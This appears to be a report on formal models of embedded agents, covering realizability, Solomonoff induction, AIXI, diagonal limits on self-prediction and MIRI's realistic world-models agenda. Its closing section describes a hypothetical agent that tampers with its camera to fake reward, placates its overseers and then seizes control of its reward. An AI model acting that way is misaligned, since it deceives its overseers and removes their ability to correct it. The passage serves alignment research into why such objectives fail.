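# Formal models of agents that cannot directly reach the truth about themselves

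## What does it mean for the truth about an agent to lie outside its reach?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The best-developed mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should learn place it outside the world it is learning about, connected to that world only by its observations and actions. Real agents are part of the world. A person or a computer program is made of the same matter as its surroundings, takes up space in them and changes them just by operating, so a complete and correct account of the world would have to include an account of the agent.

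Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent of this kind *embedded*. They contrast it with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can in principle hold every game he might be playing in his head, because his head is not part of any of them.

An agent's *environment* is everything outside it, and the *universe* is the environment plus the agent. The standard theory is about how agents learn their environments, and it provides a strong guarantee if one condition holds.

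### Prediction with a class of hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that is on or off at each tick of a clock, and must give a probability for the next tick. It starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world to which it gives some probability. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of ons and offs, and each carries a prior weight, a positive number for how strongly the agent believes it before seeing any data. The weights add up to one. To predict, the agent uses the weighted average of all its hypotheses, the *Bayesian mixture*. Written out, the mixture m gives a sequence x the probability

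m(x) = w₁·h₁(x) + w₂·h₂(x) + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hypotheses and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights.

A mixture gives weight 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, "the lamp is always on" and "a fair coin decides at every tick". The lamp is on for the first three ticks. The always-on hypothesis gave that probability 1 and the coin hypothesis gave it 1/8, so the mixture gave it 9/16. By Bayes' rule, the always-on hypothesis now has weight 8/9, and the mixture's probability for "on" at the fourth tick is 17/18. Learning here is only reweighting. A hypothesis gains weight whenever it gave the observed symbol a higher probability than the mixture did.

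*Realizability* is the assumption that the true description of the world is in the class, and so has some positive weight w. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w times the true probability, so the probability it gives is always at least w times the true one. Most of the theory depends on this property, which is called *dominance*.

The guarantee comes from taking logarithms. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and ten bits if p was about one in a thousand. Losses add up along a sequence, so the mixture's total loss on x is log₂(1/m(x)), while a forecaster who knew the true description t from the start would lose log₂(1/t(x)). Since m(x) is at least w·t(x), the difference between the two is at most log₂(1/w), however long the sequence is. If the truth starts with weight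 w = 2⁻²⁰, a little under one in a million, the agent's initial ignorance adds at most 20 bits to its total loss over all time.

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who did most to develop this theory, shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that a predictor that always guesses the mixture's most probable symbol makes at most 20 errors, ever, in a deterministic world whose true description has weight 2⁻²⁰. Each error means that the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2. This at least halves the probability the mixture assigns to the whole sequence so far, which can never fall below 2⁻²⁰. In a random world whose true description has weight w, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w), or about 13.9 for the same weight. The mixture's probability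 for a given symbol is therefore expected to be off by more than 0.1 at most about 1,400 times in an infinite run.

All of this requires w to be positive. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, and this can happen even to a hypothesis the agent hasn't left out. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses the old example of the ravens. An agent spreads its belief evenly over every possible fraction of black ravens, from none to all. Every range of fractions has positive probability, but "all ravens are black" is a single point, so it has zero probability. After seeing a thousand ravens, all black, the agent gives a probability of about 0.1% to the next million all being black, and it never comes to believe the general law.

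Leaving the truth out of the class can be harmless if the class contains a close enough hypothesis. Hutter shows that the bound grows by only c if the total expected divergence of some hypothesis in the class from the truth never exceeds a constant c. This condition is demanding because the total must stay within c forever. When no hypothesis meets it, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* calls the truth's membership in the class "essential in general", which can be illustrated with a coin.

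### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. The agent's class has two members, which start with equal weight. In one, heads has probability 1/3, and in the other, 2/3. A head is twice as likely under 2/3 as under 1/3, so every head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every tail halves them. After any number of tosses the odds are 2ᵈ to 1, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails.

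With a fair coin, d is a random walk that steps up or down with equal chance. It returns to zero and passes every other level infinitely often, but it spends most of its time far from zero. When heads lead by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the agent is 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that it is at least that sure of one bias or the other. At some later time it will be equally sure of the opposite. Both beliefs are false, and more data tends to make the agent more confident.

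This is a known problem in statistics. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) contains a version with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, in which a naive Bayesian may well be strongly convinced that one model is better, although both are equally bad. In Autzen's *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, the agent assumes only that the coin is biased one way or the other, by an unspecified amount. Autzen counts the result against Bayesian inference as an account of science.

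The general theory goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may have more than one member, and it need not converge within that set. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) restates that these are the hypotheses closest to the truth in cross entropy, meaning those with the lowest expected loss in the sense used above. For the fair coin, 1/3 and 2/3 tie, so belief keeps wandering between them. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 2/3 is closer than 1/3, and the agent becomes permanently certain of 2/3, which is still wrong.

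Each of the two hypotheses loses on average about 0.085 bits more per toss than the truth would, so no constant c bounds the divergence. Over 10,000 tosses, the mixture loses roughly 810 bits more than a forecaster who knew that the coin was fair. This is somewhat less than the 850 extra bits that either hypothesis alone would lose on average, because the mixture can lean towards whichever side has come up more often. An agent that had spread its belief evenly over all possible biases would have lost only about six bits more than the forecaster.

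The argument for dominance still applies to every hypothesis in the class, true or false, so the agent is never more than one bit worse than the better of its two bad hypotheses. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey on the institute's website, recommends thinking of hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their record. The agent is guaranteed to do about as well as the best of them. Without realizability, it loses nearly every other guarantee one might want for its beliefs. The weights can oscillate forever. Stated probabilities can fail to match frequencies, as when our agent puts heads at 2/3 through a long stretch in which half the tosses are heads. Estimates of averages and of hidden quantities can be badly off, and the agent may misidentify what causes what. This may be tolerable for an agent that only forecasts. But an agent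 that plans has to use its hypotheses to predict what would happen if it acted differently, and a good forecasting record doesn't guarantee that those predictions are right.

### Making the class as large as possible

The natural remedy is a class so large that the truth could hardly be missing. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* predicts with a mixture over all computer programs. A universal computer, which can run any program, runs a program whose bits are set by fair coin tosses, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. A program of length n comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. If the shortest program for the true probabilities is n bits long, the loss bound above is n bits, up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer.

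Some of these programs print a few symbols and then stop, or go on running without ever printing another. Their share of the probability goes to no next symbol, so the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than one. A probability assignment that can fall short in this way is called a *semimeasure*. No one can remove all these programs beforehand, because no general method can decide whether a program will halt.

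The size of the class also has a price in computability, and three grades of it matter from here on.

- A quantity is *computable* if some program delivers it to any accuracy one asks for in advance, as programs do for π.
- It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below with ever better estimates but never says how far there is still to go. The chance that a randomly chosen program halts is like this: run all programs side by side and add the share of each one that stops.
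- It is *limit-computable* if a program's guesses converge to it, possibly moving up and down on the way, with no known point at which they are good enough.

Each grade includes the one before it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact definitions, using "estimable" for what the list calls computable. Solomonoff's mixture is lower semicomputable. Its forecast for the next symbol is a quotient of two lower semicomputable numbers. As the approximations to both numbers increase, their quotient can rise or fall, so the forecast is only limit-computable.

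*AIXI* extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines it over programs that take the agent's actions as input and print its observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce its history so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. It then calculates the expected total reward, up to some horizon, of every possible plan for acting and responding to later observations, and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI, but it defines ideal behaviour for an agent that knows only that some program generates its environment.

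MIRI lists two results that extend the guarantees from forecasts to actions, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from Solomonoff's distribution, which is nearly true by definition. The second concerns a variant that uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current weight and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This variant eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random bits can produce.

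Hutter regards realizability as a very weak assumption for a class this size, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than anything it has to learn about. Every environment in its class is computable but AIXI is not, so its hypotheses do not include any universe that contains AIXI, even if the rest of that universe is computable. This seems to me a stronger objection than one based on exotic physics, since it holds even if Hutter is right about physics.

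### Three ways to miss the truth about oneself

**The truth is not in the class.** Suppose a robot forecasts the temperature of its room, and all its hypotheses derive the temperature from the weather and the radiator. The robot's processor also heats the room, more so the harder it computes, but none of its hypotheses include this. Like the agent with the coin, the robot will shift its trust among wrong explanations, perhaps with great confidence. A designer could add the missing hypothesis in this small case. In general, though, an embedded agent cannot hold a fully detailed model of a world that includes itself because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". For ideal predictors, simply adding the predictor to its own class provably fails. The same difficulty arises between agents. If the players in a game learn about each other, each needs a *grain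 of truth*, which means assigning some positive probability to what the others actually do, but what the others do depends on their beliefs about that player.

**The agent can write the truth down but cannot evaluate it in time.** Consider a program that has a copy of its own source code, which contains the rule "at noon, turn left if the trillionth binary digit of √2 is 1, otherwise turn right". If the program hasn't computed the digit by one minute to noon, it doesn't know which way it will turn, even though it knows exactly how it will decide. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The Bayesian framework cannot represent it, because a Bayesian gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of its beliefs and would therefore know its own action as soon as it knew its own code. Logical uncertainty also interferes with ordinary learning.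 Bayes' rule adjusts the probability of a hypothesis according to the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, and an agent that cannot work out the second probability does not know how much to adjust the first. More computing time would let the program find the digit, but it would not help the robot with the warm processor.

**The truth describes the world without identifying which part is the agent.** Two identical robots stand in identical closed rooms. Both have a complete and correct description of the building and can work out all its consequences, including that at noon the lamp in the east room will turn red and the lamp in the west room will turn green. Neither robot can tell which colour it will see, because it lacks a *bridge hypothesis*, a rule that ties states of the modelled world to the agent's own experiences, such as "what I see is what the camera in the east room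 records".

A lone robot needs such a rule too. A physical description gives voltages and positions, and the robot has to get from those to "I see red". MIRI's survey credits the researcher Caspar Oesterheld with describing this as a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". In AIXI, the rule is implicit in the hypotheses. They are programs that print AIXI's own observations, so any program that simulates a whole world must also contain the code that picks those observations out. Learning about a world that contains and computes the learner is called *naturalized induction*. It requires the agent to find both a description of the world and the link between that world and its own experience.

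## Why can an ideal predictor not simply include itself?

A predictor that is supposed to learn every pattern a computer can generate cannot simply be added to its own hypothesis class. The larger class would keep every old hypothesis and add descriptions of worlds in which the predictor makes its predictions. The proof that this fails takes only a few lines.

### A sequence built from its own predictor

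A computable predictor is a program that reads the zeros and ones so far and outputs a probability for the next symbol. The following recipe builds a sequence from any such predictor.

1. Run the predictor on the empty sequence. Write down the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if both have probability 1/2.
2. Run the predictor on everything written so far, and write down the less likely symbol in the same way.
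3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The sequence is computable, because a program can follow this recipe by running the predictor and comparing two numbers. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a forecaster who knew the recipe would lose nothing. (A program cannot always tell an exact tie from a near one, but it can still pick a symbol whose probability is at most, say, 0.51, and then the loss is at least 0.97 bits per symbol.) Mathematicians call this construction a *diagonal argument*, after Georg Cantor's method of changing every entry on the diagonal of a table of sequences to produce a sequence that is not in the table.

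Laplace's rule is a simple example. After n symbols, k of them ones, it assigns a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) to the next symbol being a one. It starts at 1/2, a tie, so the recipe gives 0. The probability of a one is now 1/3, so the recipe gives 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the recipe gives 0 again. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. A better predictor could also check for alternation, but the same recipe would then produce a different sequence, on which that predictor fails.

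Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so the shortest program for the sequence is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for the predictor.

The loss bound from the previous section limits a mixture's loss if the mixture gives the true hypothesis positive weight. The loss on the sequence built from a computable mixture grows without limit, so that mixture must give the sequence no weight. Every computable mixture therefore leaves out some computable sequence, and a predictor that can learn all computable sequences is not computable.

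Hilary Putnam published the original argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates it as a conflict between two conditions on an inductive method. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both conditions. The argument holds even with unlimited time and memory, so faster computers would not help.

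Putnam's argument does not rule out self-models in general. A designer can add any particular computable sequence to a predictor's class, including the one built to defeat it, but this creates a new predictor that a different sequence defeats. A predictor can also succeed at a less ambitious goal. For every n, Legg constructs a predictor that learns all sequences generated by programs of up to n bits. This predictor is itself little more than n bits long, and no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn all of these sequences.

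### What Solomonoff's class gains and loses

The mixture of all computable hypotheses exists as a mathematical object, but no program can list exactly the hypotheses that belong in it. If a program could, the mixture would be computable, and the recipe would produce a computable sequence that the mixture had left out.

Solomonoff's class avoids this by admitting programs that may stop producing output. Listing all programs is easy when there is no need to check which ones continue. The resulting class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and some of its members dominate all the others. Solomonoff's mixture is one of these, so in that sense it does include itself.

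The difficulty returns with the mixture's forecasts, which are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg proves by a second diagonal argument that they cannot be lower semicomputable. Suppose a program could approach the forecasts from below. Once its estimate for "the next symbol is 1" passed 1/2, the true forecast would have to be above 1/2 as well. The program could then build a sequence by searching for a number of ones after which the estimate passes 1/2, writing those ones followed by a 0, and repeating the search from there. Each search ends, because a finite string followed by ones forever is computable, and Solomonoff's predictor eventually gives the correct next symbol a high probability on every computable sequence. But the resulting sequence is also computable, and it contains infinitely many zeros at points where the predictor gave a one a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the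 predictor's ability to learn it.

Making the predictor more powerful does not solve the problem. Suppose it can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever halt. The predictor can now compute its old forecasts, but its class should also grow to include everything that programs with the oracle can generate, and those programs cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle. An oracle that may randomize its answers can solve it, as a later section explains.

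Anyone using Solomonoff's forecasts would have to stop refining them at some point and act. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises the same objection to defending the theory as an ideal for real systems to approximate. Any computable approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, so it lacks the universality that made the ideal attractive.

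### AIXI in a world with a second AIXI

AIXI inherits this gap, which appears when its environment contains a second AIXI. Suppose the two meet in a corridor where each must step left or right. The first agent's observations depend on the second's actions, which no program can compute. The first agent's class of environments therefore doesn't include the true one, and the same is true for the second agent. Each can model the other only as some computable mechanism.

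They may still get past each other. In a simple enough world, the second AIXI might settle permanently on one action, which a short program would predict perfectly. But the first AIXI loses its guarantee, because the true environment has no positive weight and so the loss bound does not apply. It could end up like the agent in the previous section that had two wrong theories of a fair coin.

The corridor example also shows why a somewhat larger class isn't enough. If each agent's class grew to include the old AIXI, each agent would plan with a new, more powerful mixture and so would again lie outside the class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that securing a grain of truth for any non-trivial class is a challenging task. Theorems about learning in games, discussed later in this report, make the difficulty precise.

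### A predictor with a time limit

A predictor can fail to include itself even if it considers only short, fast programs rather than everything computable. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers an inductor that admits only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between one observation and the next. The inductor has to run these programs to make a prediction, which takes it more than t steps. A world that contains the inductor has to carry out this computation too, so it also needs more than t steps between observations. The inductor therefore excludes every such world and gives its own existence probability zero.

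Raising the limit is futile because the inductor's own running time rises with it. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits. If each may run for 1,000 steps, the inductor takes up to a billion steps per turn. Raising the limit to a billion steps would admit a world that contains this inductor, but the new inductor would take up to a million billion steps.

The length limit is less of an obstacle, because instructions to run all programs up to a given length for a given number of steps are short. For large limits, they are far shorter than the longest programs the inductor considers.

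Soares does not discuss one possible way out. The inductor judges programs only by what they print, and a fast program might print the right observations without computing everything that happens in the world. If the inductor watches the tides, for example, its own calculations don't affect what it observes, and it can predict very well with a model that leaves those calculations out.

But the inductor fails if it watches a lamp wired to do the opposite of whatever the inductor predicts. Suppose the million programs have equal weight and the inductor predicts whatever the majority of the surviving programs print. Every prediction is wrong, so every turn eliminates at least half of the survivors, and after twenty turns none is left. No program in the class prints what this lamp does, even though the lamp's behaviour takes hardly longer to compute than the inductor's. More generally, Legg observes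 that the diagonal argument holds under any reasonable limit on time or memory, because reversing one bit takes almost no extra computation.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent must be able to reason about environments it cannot compute, which involves the logical uncertainty described in the previous section.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

A computer program can contain a complete description of itself without an endless regress in which each description has to include a further description of itself. So Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head is not a point about storage, though it is easy to read that way.

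In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. It implies that a programmer can always write the instruction "obtain the text of this program" and find a real program that carries it out. Such a program can consist of some instructions and a stored text, which is a copy of the instructions with a blank where the stored text should go. When the program runs, it fills the blank in the stored text with the stored text itself, and the result is the text of the complete program. If the instructions take up a thousand characters, the whole program takes up roughly two thousand. Programmers call this *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Demski and Garrabrant use it in an example where the program for an agent and the program for its universe refer to each other.

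A program with its own text can answer some questions about itself without any trouble. It can count its characters, or check whether it contains the word "left". The trouble starts with questions about what it will do, as in this program:

1. Obtain the text of this program.
2. Run the program with that text until it prints something.
3. If it printed 0, print 1. Otherwise, print 0.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that line 1 can be carried out. On line 2, the program starts a copy of itself, which reaches its own line 2 and starts another copy, and so on, so the program never prints anything. Replacing the simulation with a cleverer analysis would not help, because if the analysis always gave an answer, line 3 would make that answer false.

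Suppose we add a time limit to line 2, so that the program stops and prints 0 after 1,000 steps without an answer. The copy also has to get through 1,000 steps of simulation before it can print anything, so it never finishes in time, and the original prints 0. An onlooker with more time could find this out by running the program to the end, or much faster by using the reasoning above.

An agent can hold its complete source code, but it cannot simulate its whole computation step by step and still have time to use the result. A shortcut is possible if making the prediction doesn't cause the agent to act differently from what it predicted. If an agent does whatever it predicts it will do, any prediction it makes will come true, but its code alone doesn't settle which one to make.

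### Forecasters who are sure of their own calibration

Statisticians faced a related problem in asking whether forecasters can trust their own probabilities. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster well calibrated if the events to which he gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for other percentages. Dawid proves that a coherent Bayesian, who holds consistent probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, gives probability 1 to being well calibrated if he learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid regarded this as damaging to the theory of coherence, since real forecasters have good reason to suspect that they are miscalibrated.

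*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no prior can justify this confidence for every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose, as in the diagonal sequence, that it rains on exactly those days when the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% or less. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one, so the forecaster is badly wrong about at least one group, however long he continues. But he gives the first n days of this weather a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. He therefore gives the whole sequence probability zero, which is why the two theorems are compatible.

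Both results apply even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power, provided that the weather can depend on the forecast. Real weather doesn't, but an agent's actions may well depend on what it expects itself to do. If an agent habitually does what it considers less likely, its forecasts about itself will be miscalibrated, even though it was certain beforehand that they would be well calibrated. Oakes's theorem rules out a self-model that is guaranteed to be calibrated in every possible case, but an agent with steadier habits could still be well calibrated about what it actually does.

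### Measuring and predicting from the inside

Two further results concern physical systems rather than programs. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, asks what an observer can find out about a system that contains the observer. Suppose the whole system is three switches and the observer is two of them. The system has eight possible states but the observer has only four, so some different states of the system must leave the observer in the same state, and the observer cannot tell them apart. The general theorem, as restated in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), is that an observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if the part that makes up the observer is the same in both.

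Breuer's result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly. It assumes that the observer's state does not fully determine the state of the rest of the system, and it concerns exact knowledge of all *present* states. An observer can still distinguish many of these states, keep a rough model of the whole system, or store its own source code, which is only a small, unchanging part of its state.

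In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts applies a diagonal argument to the observer's own state. Aerts assumes that a perfect observation must give the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, and that the observer could also make the observation with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped. It follows that there are some yes-or-no properties of itself that the observer cannot observe perfectly. This result, too, rules out only complete and flawless self-observation.

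*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) covers observation, prediction and memory with one definition. An *inference device* is a pair of functions, X and Y, on the set U of all possible histories of the universe. X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question put to it, and Y gives its final answer, yes or no. The device *infers* a feature of the universe if, for every value the feature could take, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "does the feature have this value?" in every history compatible with that setup.

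For each device, at least one yes-or-no feature fails this test, namely the opposite of the device's own answer. Suppose a computer will show "yes" or "no" on its screen at noon, and the question is whether it will show "no". If it shows "yes", the correct answer is "no", and vice versa. This holds even if someone has stored the correct answer in the computer's memory beforehand.

Wolpert shows that a question the computer cannot answer correctly need not mention its screen. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics determine which states at one o'clock follow from the possible noon states with "yes" on the screen. If H is the set of those one o'clock states, the computer can be asked at noon whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. Answering "yes" puts the universe in H, and answering "no" puts it outside H, so either answer is wrong. Wolpert takes this to refute, in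 a limited sense, Laplace's claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

The proof assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the speed of the computer. Inference here requires certainty, so a device that is right in all but one of the compatible histories has not inferred the feature. The limit applies to each device separately. Wolpert proves that for any single feature of the universe, there is a possible device that infers it. For example, a second computer could correctly report what the first one's screen will show, as long as the first computer's answer does not depend on the report.

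## What did MIRI's work on realistic world-models ask for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to keep very capable AI systems aligned with human interests. In 2014 it put the embedded agent's learning problem on its research agenda. Its researchers wanted an exact statement of the problem before anyone tried to solve it, even if the statement involved quantities that no computer could calculate.

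Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain this order of work with the history of chess machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the final positions. The full tree is far too big to search, but without the ideas of trees and backtracking it would be hard to explain why we should expect any practical chess program to play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar ideas for general intelligence.

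MIRI's researchers did not think that testing could replace such a theory. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search process modelled on evolution, to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that had seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

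In a 2015 report on two problems of realistic world-models, Soares develops that part of MIRI's agenda. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists it as the fifth of six reports that set out the agenda. Soares begins with agents that are separate from their environments, because theorists already know how to score them.

### A score for predictors

Defining a prediction problem takes three choices: which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each of them, and how much each environment counts. In Solomonoff's problem, an environment is any program M that prints zeros and ones, one per turn. Before turn t, the predictor A sees all the earlier bits and gives a probability Aₜ that the next bit, Mₜ, will be 1. Its score in that environment is

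S(A, M) = Σ [Mₜ·log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ)·log(1 − Aₜ)]

with one term for every turn on which M prints something. Since Mₜ is either 0 or 1, one half of each term vanishes. The other half is the logarithm of the probability that A gave to the bit that came up. This is the logarithmic loss from the first section with a minus sign in front, so a perfect score is zero. The predictor's overall score is

SI(A) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ·S(A, M)

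where the sum runs over all programs M, and n is the length of M in bits. The sum can be infinite, but Soares considers it useful for comparing predictors all the same.

As an example of how the score works, suppose there are only three environments, each four turns long. A one-bit program prints 1111 and has weight 1/2. The other two programs are two bits long, print 0000 and 0101, and have weight 1/4 each. A predictor that always gives probability 1/2 loses one bit per turn in every environment and scores −4. A predictor that gives 1111 probability 1 has a perfect score in that environment and a score of minus infinity in the other two. The Bayesian mixture of the three programs loses one bit if the sequence is 1111, because only the first symbol is uncertain, and two bits otherwise. Its overall score is −1.5, and no predictor can do better.

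The formula for SI does not refer to how a predictor works, so it applies equally to a lookup table, a neural network or a human being, and it defines the problem without presupposing a solution. The solution can be derived from the formula. After any sequence of observations, let a be the total weight of the surviving programs that print 1 next, and b the total weight of those that print 0. The predictor's answer p adds a·log p + b·log(1 − p) to its score. This is largest when p = a/(a + b), which is the forecast of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff himself instead posed the problem by describing its ideal solution.

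The weights determine what counts as learning. If a single environment had all the weight, the best predictor would have that environment built in. Giving every program some weight, and shorter programs more, rewards a predictor for favoring simple explanations, a preference Soares traces to William of Ockham.

### A score for agents

Hutter's problem adds actions. An environment is now a program that takes the list of the agent's actions so far and returns an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. Only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, whatever the agent does, are allowed. If R(A, M) is the total reward that agent A collects in environment M, the agent's overall score is

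LH(A) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ·R(A, M)

with the same weights as before. Legg and Hutter proposed this in 2007 as a universal measure of intelligence. An environment with a weight of 1/8 that pays 1 for pressing a certain button on the first turn adds 1/8 to the score of every agent that presses it.

Here, too, the score leads to an ideal solution, AIXI. Soares regards it as a full solution to Hutter's problem apart from some quibbles, such as its fixed planning horizon. For example, an AIXI that looks h steps ahead might have a button that gives a reward of −1 when pressed, +10 after h steps, and −100 on the step after that. AIXI learns exactly what the button does but keeps pressing it forever, because the loss of 100 is always just beyond its horizon.

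Soares thinks real agents face a different problem from Hutter's because they are part of their environments and because people's goals for them are not about what the agents observe. If the two problems were the same, he writes, the problem of general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI.

### Three choices without agreed answers

None of the three choices has an agreed answer for an agent that is part of its world.

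Almost no program contains a given agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on every program as a possible world. The obvious choice is to use only the programs that embed the agent's algorithm, but "embed" has been hard to define. Suppose the algorithm adds up a column of numbers. If a world must contain the algorithm's exact text, the definition excludes a world where a computer runs the same algorithm in another programming language. If a world only needs some translation that matches its states to the algorithm's steps, the definition includes too much, because under a sufficiently contrived translation, leaves blowing in the wind would count as adding up the column.

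The class must also contain the real world, and Soares is not sure that even the class of all programs contains it. The Standard Model of particle physics seems to be computable to any finite precision. But scientists once saw reality as Newtonian, and an agent meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge should not have the physics of their day built into it.

Scoring is harder because an embedded agent can change what it will see. A predictor that breaks its own camera can forecast darkness from then on and always be right. Soares asks whether an agent should score higher for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The world can also change the agent. If a power surge rewrites half of its program, it isn't obvious whether later predictions are still that agent's.

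The prior should presumably give simple worlds more weight than complicated ones, but measuring simplicity requires knowing what kind of thing a possible reality is. A world with very simple laws can also be so large that specifying the agent's location takes many bits, so defining the prior requires deciding whether those bits count toward the world's complexity.

Soares expected the answers to be uncomputable, as Solomonoff's are, but hoped they would help with questions such as how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs. Restricting Solomonoff induction to short, fast programs does not provide the answers, because the restricted inductor assigns probability zero to its own existence (see the previous section).

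### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show that the separation between agent and environment can affect what an agent should do. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This takes an enormous amount of computation. The box also contains a thermometer, and it destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward is therefore 0 for either action if the agent overheats, and otherwise 1 for P and 10 for X.

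Hutter's framework cannot express this game. Consider two agents that both choose X on the first turn. One happens to have the answer to the hash stored in its memory and stays cool. The other finds the answer by trying billions of inputs and overheats. In the game, the first agent gets 10 and the second gets 0. But an environment in Hutter's sense receives only a list of actions, and the two agents send the same list, so it has to give both the same reward. The same is true of P. An agent that takes one prize straight away gets 1, and an agent that works on the hash, overheats, gives up and then takes one prize gets 0. (Dividing the rewards by ten would bring them within Legg and Hutter's limit, but it would not remove the contradiction.)

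Counting heat among the agent's outputs, so that an action becomes a pair such as "X, cool" or "X, hot", does not repair the framework. The environment can then assign the right rewards, but AIXI plans as if it could choose any output, so it would pick "X, cool". Whether an agent can produce that output depends on its hardware and its algorithm. For instance, it might manage by spreading the calculation over several hours, if the box allowed it that long. A framework that places the agent outside the environment cannot represent these facts about the agent.

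Scoring an agent in this game therefore requires finding it in a model of the world and working out what it *could have done*. AIXI can work out an action's consequences by running an environment program with that action as input. A deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent has no such input to change. The agent will do only one thing, and Soares asks what it means to say what "would happen" if the part of the world labelled "agent" gave a different output. He considered this kind of reasoning poorly understood, and the 2014 agenda treats it separately, under decision theory.

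### Finding diamond in a world-model

The second mismatch between Hutter's problem and reality is that the problem scores agents by what they observe. This would remain a mismatch even if agents were cleanly separate from their environments. Suppose an agent receives video from a camera and gets a reward whenever smiling human faces appear on the screen. An agent with a high Legg–Hutter score may well put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people punish it for tampering, it has a reason to placate them until it can take permanent control of the reward. Soares concludes that a score should depend instead on what happens in the world.

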